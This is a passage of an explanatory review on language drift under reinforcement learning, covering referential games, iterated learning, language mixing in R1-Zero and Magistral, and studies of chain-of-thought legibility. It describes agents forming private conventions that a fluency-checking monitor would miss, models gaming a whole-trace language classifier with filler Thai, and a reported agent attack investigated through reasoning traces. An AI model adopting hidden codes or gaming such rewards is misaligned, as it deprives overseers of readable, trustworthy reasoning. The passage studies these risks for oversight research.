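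The human listeners did no better than chance with a speaker that had learned from reward alone, without any English, although its training partner chose correctly 98% of the time. The other speakers started as captioning models, and the researchers added the reward in different ways. In the table, log probabilities closer to zero indicate less drift, and the success rates are for the harder pairs of scenes.

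| Training of the speaker | Structural score | Semantic score | Success with partner | Success with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning only | −8.6 | −7.7 | 77% | 78% |
| Reward after captioning | −442 | −280 | 82% | 62% |
| Same, with a KL penalty | −11.8 | −10.8 | 79% | 69% |
| Reward and captioning together | −10.7 | −10.6 | 90% | 69% |
| Direct reranker | −10.2 | −8.8 | 92% | 81% |
| Listener-based reranker | −10.0 | −8.6 | 83% | 86% |

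Fine-tuning the captioning model on the reward produced the worst structural drift, with messages such as "it is camping camping camping". A KL penalty prevented most of this, but people still did worse with these messages than with ordinary captions. Continuing to train on captions alongside the reward also kept most of the grammar, but left a gap of 21 percentage points between the partner's performance and people's.

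The two rerankers protected grammar better by leaving the captioning model unchanged. For each scene, the frozen model proposed 20 captions, and reinforcement learning trained only a small component that chose among them. The direct reranker learned to score each sentence given the two scenes. It sometimes used "tree" for the ground, perhaps because it could choose an inaccurate caption that happened to work with its partner. The listener-based reranker estimated how likely a listener would be to pick the target after each sentence, and weighed this against the sentence's probability as a caption. Of the speakers trained with the reward, it was the only one that people understood at least as well as its partner did.

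The semantic score is only a rough measure of meaning, because bad grammar also lowers it. This is why the speaker that wrote about camping scored so badly on both measures.

In one example of pragmatic drift, the speaker's message was "Mike has a hat". Mike had a hat in both scenes, so a person could only guess which scene was meant, but the listener chose correctly. An invented example shows how the two might have reached that point. One scene is dark and the other light, and in both, Mike has a hat and Jenny is sitting. At first the speaker happens to mention the hat 60% of the time when the target is dark and 40% of the time when it is light. Otherwise it mentions Jenny.

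A listener can exploit this habit. If it picks the dark scene whenever it reads about the hat, and the light scene whenever it reads about Jenny, it will be right 60% of the time. The speaker then gets more reward by mentioning the hat for dark targets, so it does this more often, going from 60% of the time toward 100%. Eventually "Mike has a hat" means "choose the dark scene", and the pair never fails. A person who knows English but not this convention will be right only half the time. The structural and semantic measures detect nothing wrong, because every message is grammatical and true.

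Lazaridou and colleagues tested whether this could happen even with wording that was guaranteed to be good. They limited the direct reranker to captions that people had written for the target scene, then trained more and more parts of the two agents with reinforcement learning.

| Parts that learned from the reward, besides the listener's language component | Success with partner | Success with people |
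|---|---|---|
| Reranker | 88% | 92% |
| Reranker and speaker's vision | 92% | 90% |
| Reranker and both agents' vision | 96% | 88% |

The partner improved while people got slightly worse, falling from 92% to 88%. If each of these figures rests on 400 human judgements, as in the main experiment, chance alone could plausibly explain the decline. The important point is that the partner's improvement did not carry over to people, because no inspection of the captions would have revealed this.

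Training against a frozen listener that had learned from well-chosen human captions was a partial remedy. Human success rose from 69% to 75% for the fine-tuned speaker with a KL penalty and from 81% to 86% for the direct reranker. It barely changed for the listener-based reranker, and it fell from 71% to 68% for a speaker trained on both reward and captions, with less weight on the captions.

### Seeded iterated learning

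Freezing a partner also limits how much a pair can learn. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, let both agents learn but interrupted them regularly. Their method borrows from research on how human languages evolve, where each generation learns from a limited sample of what the previous generation says. For the French, English and German game, one cycle worked like this:

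1. Copy the current pair of agents, called the students, to make a pair of teachers.
2. Train the teachers together on the German translation for 4,000 steps, during which their English can start to drift.
3. Have the first teacher translate French captions into English, always choosing its most likely next word.
4. Train the first student to imitate those translations for only 200 steps.
5. Let the second student practise with the first for 300 steps, and start again from the new students.

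The short imitation phase acts as a filter, because a student with little time to learn should pick up regular patterns that apply to many sentences and miss oddities that apply to few. In most cycles, a separate language model did assign higher probability to the students' English than to that of the teachers they had just imitated.

Before the game, the agents scored 29.4 for English and 15.7 for German. Ordinary joint training raised the German score to 27.1 but lowered the English score to 14.5. Seeded iterated learning raised German to 28.3 and kept English at 29.4. The best-known alternative, supervised self-play, replays human translations throughout training, much as Lewis and colleagues had done. It scored 19.2 for English and 27.4 for German with a low weight on the human text, and 30.8 and 24.6 with a high weight. A middle weight came close to seeded iterated learning in both languages.

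The agent trained by seeded iterated learning still wrote some very poor sentences, despite its good average scores. It translated a caption about a man in a harness climbing a rock wall as "a man that the datawall of the datad". It had also mistranslated this caption before the game, as "a man named after a rock man". In a small human evaluation, people clearly preferred the English produced by seeded iterated learning to that of the unprotected agents, but the comparison with supervised self-play was inconclusive.

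When Lu and colleagues stopped the cycles and continued with ordinary joint training, the English score immediately began to fall while the German score kept rising. The same thing happened at all three points where they tried this, so the pressure toward drift had not gone away. They trained the models by passing the error in the German back through the English words with a mathematical approximation, rather than with a policy gradient, and the English still drifted. A training signal that depends only on the result seems to be enough to cause drift, whether or not the algorithm is reinforcement learning.

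A second paper by the same team combined the two remedies. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, first found a weakness in each. With supervised self-play, the English score suddenly collapsed after about 150,000 steps, and this happened reproducibly. Agents trained by seeded iterated learning did not collapse, but they assigned lower probabilities to real human translations. The combined method changes only the teachers' training, which now minimizes

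task loss + α · loss on human translations

while the students continue to learn by imitating the teachers. It ended with the highest English score of the methods and no collapse, at a similar German score. It predicted human translations better than seeded iterated learning did, though still not as well as supervised self-play.

The researchers also compared the directions in which the two losses pushed the first agent's weights. The directions were unrelated for most of supervised self-play, but began to oppose each other when the English collapsed. The human translations came from talks and the task used captions, so the two kinds of text may have come into conflict. The team acknowledges that the timing is only a correlation, but it suggests that replaying human text works best if the text resembles the task.

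### Why more tasks can protect meanings

All of these methods add something to the training to limit drift. In *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (2021), Jacob, Lewis and Andreas argue that training on a wider range of tasks can also help. They studied pairs in which one agent writes instructions in natural language and another carries them out. They prove that training on several tasks eliminates semantic drift in a simple family of signalling games, and report that it reduces drift in a complex strategy game.

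For example, the agents in Lee and colleagues' game could use "punk" to mean "child" and lose almost no reward, because they translated only captions, where children are common and punks are rare. If they had also needed to translate concert reviews, the second agent would have kept meeting "punk" in its old sense, and reading it as "child" would have caused errors. A word with many uses is harder to redefine, because the pair loses reward unless every use changes together.

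The protection is weaker for a word that appears in only one kind of task. It also does not rule out every task switching to a completely new code at once. But training changes the model in small steps, and most of the steps toward that code would reduce the reward.

### From two agents to one reasoning model

A reasoning model writes a trace and then reads it to produce an answer, so it takes both roles in these games. The writer and reader share the same weights, so each update changes both. The closest comparison is therefore joint training, the condition in which drift was worst. The partner can't be frozen when it is the model being trained, but a developer could have a separate, frozen model read the trace and give the answer, and reward the writer based on that answer. Roytburg and colleagues' test, in which weaker models continue a stronger model's trace, is similar to the use of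 human listeners in Lazaridou and colleagues' game. If a trace helps its writer but no other reader, its words may have acquired meanings that only the writer uses.

There are also reasons to expect less drift in a single model. Two agents that learned separately misunderstand each other at first. In Lu and colleagues' game, the two translators' errors compounded, and much of the pair's gain came from adjusting to each other. A single model already understands its own words, so it has less to gain from a new convention. It can also still see the question when it writes the answer, whereas the second translator never saw the French and had to rely on the English. On an easy problem, a reasoning model can therefore ignore part of its trace, and odd words there are more likely to be useless than to carry a hidden meaning.

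The agents were also tiny by current standards. Lee and colleagues' translators had a single layer with 256 units, and they knew English mainly from translated talks. A modern base model has learned from vastly more text, so its English should be much harder to change. The speed and severity of the drift in these games are therefore weak evidence of how a modern model would drift. Reasoning models also use the same common words for mathematics, programming and science, which should protect those words from drift in the way that Jacob and colleagues describe. A rare word such as "vantage" has fewer other uses and so should be less protected, but it is unclear whether this explains the odd vocabulary of models such as o3.

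The logic of the reward does carry over. If words matter only through their effect on a reader that is also learning, training can settle on a usage that works only for that writer and reader. The hat example matters most for oversight because the change leaves no visible trace, so a monitor that checks only for fluent and accurate sentences would miss it.

The question arises again with current groups of agents, many of which work by sending each other text. *What happens if AI agents start speaking their own language?* (Eadicicco, 2026), a CNN article from October 2026, describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. METR's researchers examined about 1,300 raw reasoning traces. These were key to the investigation, so the text must have been largely readable. Chris Painter, who helps lead METR, worries that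 future investigators will find "numbers everywhere" in such records. Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology told Eadicicco that models could adopt a shorthand for their own use, which would probably look like gibberish to people.

Both describe what might happen to an agent's own reasoning, not observed changes in the messages agents exchange. Those messages could drift for the reasons Lazaridou and colleagues found if developers trained the agents together and rewarded only the group's result. Investigators could find repeated words and broken grammar by reading a sample of the messages. To find private conventions, they would also need to test whether a model from outside the group could act on the messages.

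## Language mixing in models trained in the manner of R1-Zero

Drift occurs in large models as well as in small agents playing games. DeepSeek's R1-Zero has 671 billion parameters, and its reasoning traces mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek built R1 partly to fix this.

### What DeepSeek saw in R1-Zero

DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning for R1-Zero because its researchers suspected that human examples would narrow the reasoning the model explored. Neither the prompt nor the reward specified a language. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its reasoning traces grew much longer.

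Words associated with checking, such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait", also became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and rose sharply after step 8,000. Rewarding a model for its answers can therefore change its wording considerably while leaving it in plain English.

*DeepSeek-R1* lists poor readability and occasional language mixing as separate problems. DeepSeek tentatively attributes the mixing to the base model having learned mostly from Chinese and English text. The training questions were also all in one of those two languages, so the model was strong in both and had no incentive to stay in one.

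DeepSeek gives less detail about the other readability problems, but some evidently involved layout. When its researchers later collected traces from a partly trained R1, they still found some chaotic, and removed those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.

### The two remedies in R1

The first remedy was to fine-tune the base model on readable traces before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek sampled R1-Zero's attempts at thousands of questions and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model used these as examples to rewrite more, and people checked the results. DeepSeek also instructed its V3 model to translate each trace into the language of the question.

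R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. To make a better product, DeepSeek had R1 write "I" more often, because users found that more engaging. DeepSeek warns that this style reflects its design choices and may lead people to trust the model too much. R1 therefore learned its readable style largely by imitation.

The second remedy was an extra reward during reinforcement learning:

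language reward = words of the trace in the target language ÷ all words of the trace

DeepSeek added the language reward directly to the other rewards. A correct attempt with 90% of its words in English earns 1.9 for accuracy and language together, while a wrong attempt entirely in English earns 1, so accuracy matters more. But the language reward can dominate on easy questions. Suppose all 16 attempts at the baker's problem are correct, half of them entirely in English and half with one word in ten in Chinese. Without the language reward, this question would contribute nothing to the update. With it, the rewards differ by 0.1 and their standard deviation is 0.05, so DeepSeek's formula gives the English attempts an advantage of +1 and the mixed ones −1.

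### How much consistency costs

DeepSeek tested the language reward on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that had learned to reason by imitating R1's traces. The model's language consistency declined steadily during reinforcement learning without the reward, but stayed stable with it. Mathematics performance was comparable with the reward, and coding performance was slightly worse. DeepSeek plots these results but gives no figures in the text.

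The experiment is weak evidence that R1 itself reasons worse when it has to stay in one language, though people often cite it for that claim. It compared two training runs of one 7-billion-parameter model, and scores fell on only one of two benchmarks. Adding any second term to the reward also changes how much each update responds to accuracy, so a bonus unrelated to language might have had a similar effect. The result may not hold for larger models, other tasks or other pairs of languages.

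DeepSeek's scores for successive versions of R1 suggest that training on the example traces caused a larger drop in performance. The table gives percentage scores on AIME, a Chinese mathematics olympiad (CNMO), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and a programming benchmark.

| Model | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 50.0 |
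| After imitating readable traces | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 63.5 |
| Finished R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The model that had imitated readable traces was much worse at mathematics than R1-Zero, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of example traces. Later training restored most of the loss, but the finished R1 still scored lower than R1-Zero on the olympiad and the science questions. R1-Zero also had more reinforcement learning, and its performance jumped when DeepSeek raised its limit to 65,536 tokens per attempt for the last part of training. That was twice the limit in R1's first round of reinforcement learning. These scores therefore can't separate any loss caused by readable wording from the effects of the other changes.

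### Magistral's bonus, and how models game such rewards

Mistral AI had the same problem with a different base model. *Magistral* (2025) describes how the company trained Magistral Medium by reinforcement learning alone, starting from a general-purpose chat model, without example reasoning traces. In early experiments without language constraints, the model often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. Mistral found these outputs coherent but undesirable for users.

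Mistral translated 10% of its English problems into French, Spanish, Italian, German, Chinese and Russian. During training, software removed formulas and code from the problem, the trace and the answer, and a classifier identified the language of each. If all three were in the same language, the attempt earned a bonus of 0.1, compared with 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format. The system prompt also asked the model to reason in the user's language. Mistral reports that these measures nearly eliminated language switching without hurting performance, and that the model could then reason in languages outside the training set.

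The finished model still did better in English, scoring 73.6% on AIME 2024 compared with between 63.7% (Chinese) and 69.3% (Spanish) in the six translations. Mistral suggests that having to reason in those languages may be responsible, but notes that the model it started from had a similar gap.

Because the classifier assigns one language to a whole trace, a model can earn the bonus without reasoning in the target language. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a problem about numbers below 2010, in which line after line begins with a little Thai and continues in English and mathematical symbols. A model that reasons better in English earns the most reward by working in English and adding enough Thai for the classifier to label the trace as Thai. The added Thai doesn't help solve the problem, so a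 bonus meant to improve readability can produce filler.

Their own method checks the language of each line. They first fine-tune a model on English traces with 30% of the steps translated into the target language. During reinforcement learning, a correct answer receives a reward of 1, plus 0.1 if a large enough share of its lines is in the target language. The required share starts at 10% and rises in stages to 95%, moving up whenever 90% of correct responses meet it. This makes it harder to earn the bonus with a single passage of Thai, though the language detector might still count a line that only opens in Thai as Thai.

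The table compares this method with simpler kinds of training on a set of mathematics problems, for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The figures are averages over French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai.

| Training | Lines in target language, 4B | Accuracy, 4B | Lines in target language, 8B | Accuracy, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of target-language traces | 83% | 21% | 89% | 25% |
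| Reinforcement learning on correctness | 1% | 33% | 7% | 40% |
| Same, with a 0.1 bonus for the whole response | 93% | 27% | 98% | 32% |
| Gradually rising line threshold | 98% | 33% | 98% | 38% |

A simple bonus like the one Mistral used lowered accuracy by 6 to 8 percentage points compared with rewarding correctness alone. This is better evidence than DeepSeek's ablation that such a bonus can reduce accuracy, but the gradual method avoided most or all of the loss, so its size evidently depends on how developers teach the model to change languages. The comparison is between reasoning mostly in English and reasoning mostly in the user's language, so it doesn't measure the value of mixing them.

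Other rewards can accidentally encourage mixing. In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to translate and write headlines in Tibetan, and rewarded outputs whose meaning was close to that of a reference text. Because their measure of meaning worked across languages, mixed-language outputs might have scored well, so they added a check on the script.

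### Which stage of training causes mixing

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) used Chinese and English versions of 500 mathematics problems to compare models from different stages of training in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*. After removing formulas and common mathematical terms, they counted each change between Chinese characters and English words. The table shows the share of the Chinese problems on which each model switched languages at least once. The QwQ models are reasoning models from Alibaba's Qwen team.

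| Model | Main training after the base model | Problems with a switch |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation and human preferences | 8.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | RLVR | 77.4% |
| QwQ-32B | RLVR, later release | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Imitation and human preferences | 8.4% |
| R1-Zero | RLVR only | 10.9% |
| R1 | Imitation, and RLVR with a language reward | 27.1% |
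| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Imitation of R1 | 21.2% |

Li and colleagues identify RLVR as the stage that triggers mixing. They argue that fine-tuning and human preferences favour text in one language, while RLVR leaves the model free to use whatever leads to the right answer. QwQ-32B-Preview's jump in mixing fits this account, but they call the conclusion preliminary because the models also differ in other ways.

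R1-Zero went straight from base model to RLVR, so on Li and colleagues' account it should show the effect most clearly, but it mixed languages barely more than DeepSeek-V3 and much less than R1. They suggest that the reason is their use of greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most likely next token. If R1-Zero gives a Chinese word a probability of 60% and an English one 40%, greedy decoding will never produce the English word. They also ran the DeepSeek models through OpenRouter, which passes requests to various hosting companies, and nostalgebraist found that the choice of host can change R1's output.

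Language mixing can also arise without reinforcement learning. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by imitation alone, using data with the mixed-language traces filtered out, but the model still switched languages on more problems than its base model did. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) compared three distilled models with their original versions on logic puzzles in six languages. All three distilled models mixed languages more on average. The researchers suspect that training on mostly Chinese and English traces made the models favor those languages.

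The 2026 experiments by Wang, Liu and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the reward. One of their models first learned to reason in the target languages, then underwent reinforcement learning that rewarded only correctness. Afterward, it wrote almost nothing in those languages. It shifted toward English rather than toward a more intricate mixture. When a model is much stronger in one language than in others, rewarding correct answers may favour that language. Mixing seems more likely when a model is similarly strong in two languages, as DeepSeek's base model is in Chinese and English.

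### How comparing attempts can amplify mixing

To see how language mixing grows during training, Li and colleagues examined saved versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained with DeepSeek's algorithm. The model responded to English mathematics problems. The paper reports that mixing increased from 25% to 100%, and a table in the appendix shows that these are percentages of responses.

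| Training step | Mixed responses | Average score, mixed | Average score, one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 400 | 66% | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| 600 | 58% | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| 800 | 73% | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| 1,200 | 86% | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.69 | None left |
| 2,400 | 100% | 0.69 | None left |

At step 0, the average over all responses is 0.32. If the scores are shares of correct answers, the standard deviation is about 0.47. The average mixed response then gets an advantage of (0.44 − 0.32)/0.47, or about +0.25, and the average response in one language gets about −0.08. The update therefore makes mixing more common, whether or not mixing caused the better scores. Once every response is mixed, the algorithm has no single-language responses to compare them with, so nothing pushes the model back toward using one language.

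The evidence for this explanation is thin. Li and colleagues write that mixed responses consistently did better, but at step 1,200 the mixed responses did worse. Every percentage is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests that each row covers only 64 responses. At step 1,200, about nine of those would be in one language. The algorithm compares attempts at the same question, but the differences in the table match a comparison that pools all responses, so some of the gap may come from differences between the questions that led to mixing and those that didn't. The starting mixing rate of 25% is also odd, because the larger distilled models in the main comparison never switched languages on English problems.

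### Languages, difficulty and subject

Wang, Lange and colleagues studied a wider range of conditions, with 15 languages, seven levels of difficulty and 18 subjects. They identified the language of each line of a trace and calculated the entropy of the resulting mix:

entropy = −Σ p · ln(p)

where p is the share of each language. Text entirely in English has an entropy of zero, and a mix of 50% English, 30% Chinese and 20% French has an entropy of about 1.03. The researchers describe averaging these shares over a dataset before calculating the entropy. By this method, a set with half its traces wholly in French and half wholly in English would count as highly mixed, although no single trace was. The method also tends to miss switches within a line, because the researchers marked lines that the software could not confidently identify as unknown.

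When the question was in English or Chinese, the models mostly reasoned in that language. They mixed languages more when the question was in another language, usually bringing in English or Chinese. A 70-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 reasoned about Arabic puzzles in Arabic, English, Persian and Chinese. The final answers stayed closer to the user's language, probably because training had rewarded or demonstrated answers in that language.

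Mixing generally increased with difficulty. For the same 70-billion-parameter model, entropy was 0.11 on elementary mathematics, 0.32 on high school mathematics and 0.39 on college mathematics. Li and colleagues likewise found that QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages a little more often per token in longer responses, which tended to be for harder problems. Science, mathematics and computing also produced more mixing than the humanities, although accuracy did not indicate that they were harder.

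Wang, Lange and colleagues used the logit lens to look for a cause inside the models. This technique treats the activations at an intermediate layer as if they were the final ones and reads off the most likely token. On Hindi puzzles, the Latin alphabet dominated most layers of the 70-billion-parameter model, and the Hindi script appeared only in layers near the end. As the puzzles got harder, Latin script became more common both in the layers and in the written traces.

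The correlations between the two ranged from 0.72 to 0.996 for Arabic and Hindi puzzles in three models. But each is calculated across only seven difficulty levels, and any two quantities that both rise with difficulty will be correlated. The result fits the idea that these models work mainly in English-like representations and sometimes fail to translate them back. A stronger test would be to change the internal representations and check whether the written language also changed.

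### Whether switching helps

If mixing languages is useful, preventing it should reduce accuracy. Li and colleagues tested this by blocking every English token while QwQ-32B-Preview answered Chinese problems. Accuracy on the 500 mathematics problems fell by 5.6 percentage points, from about 91% to 85%, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. But the model did better when restricted to Chinese on 118 fill-in-the-blank questions from the Chinese college entrance examination.

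Blocking tokens can itself do harm, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A model about to write a blocked word has to choose a less likely one and continue from it. Blocking an equal number of ordinary Chinese words would show how much of the loss comes from this interruption.

Wang, Lange and colleagues also blocked tokens, but they did so by script and tested the models on logic puzzles. For English, French and Chinese questions, three distilled models did about as well when restricted to the question's own script as when they could write freely. For Arabic, Hindi and Japanese questions, the question's own script gave the worst results, and forcing the models to use Latin or Chinese characters helped. In Hindi, switching to the Latin alphabet improved accuracy by 44% to 115% in relative terms. Allowing both Latin and Chinese characters worked no better than allowing only one, which suggests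 that the benefit didn't come from combining languages.

The most direct evidence concerns individual language switches. Li and colleagues generated responses with and without a switch at a given point, using both natural and forced switches, and recorded whether the final answer changed. Of 8,787 switches in one set of mathematics data, 7,127 made no difference to whether the answer was right, 894 helped and 766 hurt. If switches only disturbed the text at random, about as many should help as hurt, and the excess of helpful ones is small.

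They then trained a small classifier on the model's activations to predict which switches would help, and used it to allow, block or force them. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points on the main mathematics problems and 2.9 on the examination questions. Each test used about a fifth of the problems, so the model answered on average fewer than two more mathematics problems correctly, and fewer than one more examination question.

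These results favour the view that models mix languages mostly because they are stronger in some than in others, and that some switches happen to be useful. The choice of language clearly affects accuracy, and a model that moves from Hindi to English on a hard problem probably benefits. There is much weaker evidence for Li and colleagues' proposal that moving back and forth is a strategy. Both papers also cite Xie and colleagues, who found that mixing was associated with lower accuracy on a logic puzzle dataset.

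### Whether a bilingual reader can follow mixed text

Someone who knows both languages can easily read most of the published examples. In one, QwQ-32B-Preview writes a Chinese sentence about dividing by zero and ends it with "undefined". Li and colleagues point out that the usual Chinese equivalents are ambiguous and take two tokens instead of one. In others, the model uses the English name of a theorem or opens a Chinese sentence with "wait a minute". Even in QwQ-32B-Preview, only 4.3% of the tokens in responses to Chinese problems were in another language, so a reader who knew only Chinese could follow much of the text.

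Translation should resolve most of the remaining difficulty in reading mixed-language traces. DeepSeek had V3 translate R1-Zero's traces for R1's training data, though people also checked the results. A monitor that reads both languages needs no translation. So the non-Latin text in traces from OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex is not by itself a sign of a private code.

Translation would not fix R1-Zero's other readability problems, and researchers still disagree about how readable R1's traces are. Translation would also fail if a foreign word had taken on a new meaning, as "punk" did for Lee and colleagues' agents. A reader can look up 剩 from the baker's problem in a dictionary, but the dictionary won't give the meaning of "lantern". The studies of language mixing mainly counted scripts and switches between languages, and such counts would include 剩 but miss "lantern".

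## Small training runs that compare reinforcement learning with imitation

Most of the evidence on language mixing comes from comparing finished models, which differ in data, size and training. Sullivan and Koller avoided this problem by training some copies of the same small models with RLVR and others to imitate written solutions. They measured how well other models could follow the traces, so their test could in principle detect a word like "lantern".

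### Thirty runs on school arithmetic

The three base models were Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which have between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. Both kinds of training used GSM8K, a collection of school word problems with worked solutions. Frontier models solve these problems easily, but Llama and Gemma solve very few of them before this training, so GSM8K could serve as a hard task in these small runs.

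After searching for good settings, Sullivan and Koller trained each model five times with each method, changing only the random seed. The reinforcement learning runs used a variant of DeepSeek's algorithm with at least 64 attempts per question, because the base models rarely succeeded. From each run, they took the checkpoint that did best on 128 held-out questions. Because the two methods reached different accuracies, Sullivan and Koller also took a second checkpoint from each of the stronger method's runs, choosing the one closest in accuracy to the weaker method's corresponding checkpoint.

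| Model | Base, first answer | Base, last answer | After RLVR | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 6% | 2% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemma | 2% | 1% | 12% | 24% |
| Qwen | 41% | 20% | 79% | 63% |

The base models have two columns because they don't stop after answering. They keep writing and answering new questions until they run out of tokens. The checker grades only the last answer, so a base model can solve the problem and get no credit. The first column counts those cases. The two columns together suggest that untrained Qwen could already solve about 61% of the problems. Learning to stop would by itself raise its score from 20% to 61%, roughly two-thirds of its improvement under RLVR. Llama and Gemma started from totals of 8% and 3%, so most of their improvement had to come from something else. Sullivan and Koller hypothesised that drift accompanies the discovery of new behaviour,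 so they expected it in Llama and Gemma but not in Qwen.

### Guessing the answer from part of a trace

The readability test adapts one that Roytburg and colleagues used. Sullivan and Koller truncated each trace at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and gave the truncated traces to three small instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families. These readers had to predict the final answer without the question, so they couldn't solve the problem directly. A prediction counted as a success if it matched the trained model's answer, whether or not that answer was correct. A reader has a good chance of predicting 16 from "The baker sells 20 of them. 36 −", and a lower chance from "lantern shed".

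For each cut, they subtracted the readers' success on fine-tuned traces from their success on RLVR traces, and then took the area under the resulting curve. A negative area means the RLVR traces were harder to follow. In the lower half of the table, the readers were the other four runs of the same model trained by the same method.

| Readers | Checkpoints | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
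| Three instruction-tuned models | Best | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Three instruction-tuned models | Matched for accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Sibling runs | Best | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
| Sibling runs | Matched for accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

The results follow the predicted pattern, but the size of the effect is hard to judge. If the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 0.9, Qwen's 0.56 would require an average gap of 62 percentage points, which is hardly possible when the early cuts reveal so little. If each step between cuts counts as one unit, Llama's −0.24 corresponds to an average gap of less than 3 points. The second reading seems more likely, and it implies a modest loss of readability.

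Sullivan and Koller conclude from the sibling results that each Llama and Gemma run drifted in its own direction, so even a monitor trained on the same data might not understand its target. The results could also reflect the readers' arithmetic ability. The RLVR-trained Qwen models were much better at arithmetic than the fine-tuned ones, and their advantage shrank from 0.56 to 0.39 once accuracy was matched. A sharper test for private dialects would check whether each run reads its own traces better than its siblings'.

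### What else the test could be measuring

The published traces are stilted, but a person can follow them. One of the RLVR-trained Llama models writes that Siobhan has two fewer jewels than Aaron, "which is 2 - 25 = 23". A Gemma model gives Lily 100 friends instead of 50, then adds Amy's 20 extra friends and gets the correct total of 120. These look more like poor arithmetic than new vocabulary, and fine-tuned Gemma made a similar error, writing "15 - 15 = 5". Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that none of these traces are nearly as unreadable as the worst ones from frontier models.

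A reward for right answers does not penalize such mistakes if the total is right. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) found the same in models whose traces could be checked for validity. Reinforcement learning raised their accuracy but did not consistently make the traces more valid, and sometimes made them less valid.

Mistakes also lower the readability score directly, because a reader that calculates correctly will disagree with a trace leading to a wrong answer. After RLVR, 77% of Llama's answers and 88% of Gemma's were wrong. Matching checkpoints for accuracy evens out the number of wrong answers but not the kinds of mistakes behind them. Style could also affect the score, because the fine-tuned models had learned to write like GSM8K's solutions, and the readers had probably seen many such solutions in training. An unfamiliar style would then score worse even if it were just as clear.

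Sullivan and Koller checked whether the models used their traces by swapping each trace for one of similar length from another question. In most runs the probability of the original answer fell substantially, though in one of the accuracy-matched Gemma runs it fell by only 0.05. Because a trace from another question contains different numbers, the check shows that the answers depend on the calculations, but not whether the odd wording contributes anything.

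The evidence about novelty is even weaker, because it comes from comparing Qwen with two other model families. Qwen differs from them in its training data and in how well it could already do arithmetic, and either difference could explain why its wording stayed readable. Whether Qwen learned less is also debatable. Apart from gains due to learning to stop, it improved by about 18 percentage points, compared with 15 for Llama and 9 for Gemma. Llama and Gemma learned more only in proportion to where they started. Of those two, Gemma improved by the larger factor but drifted less, which Sullivan and Koller attribute to rewards so rare that training hardly changed its weights. That explanation is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis compatible with either more or less drift on a very hard task.

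These runs don't test Theorem 3, and they show no sign of the trade-off between accuracy and readability that it might suggest. For Llama and Gemma, the fine-tuned models were more accurate and more readable than the RLVR models. For Qwen, the RLVR model was more accurate and no less readable. Frontier developers may not have written solutions to imitate, though, so they can't always choose fine-tuning.

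### Training setups that produced strange text

The drift in those runs was mild. In January 2026, a team from SPAR, a mentorship programme for AI safety research, tried to produce worse drift so that researchers could study it. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes how the team further trained two small models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on mathematics. Both models had learned to reason by imitating R1. Each training step used 128 questions with five attempts at each. The team varied the sampling temperature, the KL penalty and the response length that earned the most reward.

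Temperature controls how often the software picks unlikely tokens. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the sensible next token has a probability of 99% and 1,000 irrelevant tokens share the remaining 1% equally, the irrelevant tokens together get about 13% at a temperature of 1.3 and about 32% at 1.5. Some runs also had an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability over more tokens.

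| Training pressure | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Temperature 1.5 with an entropy bonus, GSM8K | Nonsense tokens between readable steps |
| Temperature 1.3, or no entropy bonus, GSM8K | Little or no nonsense |
| Temperature 1.5 without a bonus, about 64,000 varied problems | Some nonsense, even when later sampled at temperature 1 |
| Reward for KL divergence, standard or high temperature | Readable solution followed by repeated characters |
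| Reward for KL divergence, temperature 0.3 | Often fully readable |
| Token budgets | Shorter or padded text, generally readable |

In one high-temperature trace, the model worked out how many weeks Carrie must babysit to buy an $800 phone. It subtracted her $240 trade-in, divided the remaining $560 by her weekly pay of $80 and got 7. The trace has fragments of code, Thai, Korean and Arabic between these steps. After the longer run, another trace contained "FFFFFF need to find the total number", with the Fs in place of "I". This text appeared at temperature 1, so the model had learned to write it without the noise of high-temperature sampling.

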